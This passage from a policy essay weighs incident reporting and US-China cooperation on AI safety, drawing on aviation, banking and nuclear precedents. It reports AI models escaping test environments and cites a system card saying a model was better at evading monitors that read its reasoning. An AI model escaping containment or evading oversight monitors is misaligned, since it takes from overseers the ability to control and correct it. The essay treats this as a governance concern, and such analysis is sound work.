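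AI models also change faster than aircraft. By the time an investigator works out why one model escaped, the developer may have replaced it with another that could fail in a different way. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack, but its upgrades didn't prevent the September escape.

Supporters of incident reporting have a good reply, which is that catastrophes usually need several safeguards to fail and near misses show how often each one does. Suppose a test environment lets a model out once in 100 runs, and monitors miss one escape in 50. An unnoticed escape should then happen about once in 5,000 runs. Regulators could learn both rates without waiting for a disaster. (The numbers are invented.)

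The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, which may be badly wrong. A model capable enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If monitors miss half of the escapes by such models, the figure becomes one in 200. OpenAI's system card gives some reason to worry, because GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Near-miss reports are still worth having, and the legal basis for them is growing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that include incident reporting. The gap in California's SB 53 shows that legislators need to define an incident broadly enough to include a test that goes wrong. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect that the way California applies its law will matter well beyond the state. But reports can only show how often known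 safeguards fail, so a regulator that has received no alarming reports can't conclude that a much more capable model will be safe.

### Rivals who want to win

In aviation and banking, common standards protect trade that both sides already want. If China stopped recognising American aircraft certificates, Boeing would lose sales and Chinese airlines would lose a source of planes. Similarly, closing a financial centre hurts both the foreign banks that want to enter and the locals who do business with them.

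Leadership in AI is harder to share. American and Chinese officials tend to treat each other's progress as a loss, so the country that thinks it's ahead may see a rule that slows both equally as a trap. One study in Hatz's review found that technology races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that investing in safety can backfire if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

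Another study in her review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. It also argues that a similar deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like. By that standard, it may be too early for a treaty with inspections.

Rivals have nevertheless cooperated on nuclear safety. Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and with China. He found that sharing depended heavily on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Engineers can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but they may need to work together for months on a complicated device, and each side then risks revealing secrets about its weapons.

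For AI, a warning that agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment reveals little about how a company trains its models. China and the United States could exchange such warnings even while competing. Checking that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities is much more intrusive, because inspectors might need to examine the model itself. American companies already find this kind of openness difficult with one another. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and called such sharing rare, although both companies are in San Francisco and answer to the same government.

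The nuclear precedent is therefore a reasonable argument for a hotline and shared advice on containment, but a much weaker one for sending Chinese inspectors into American data centres or American inspectors into Chinese ones.
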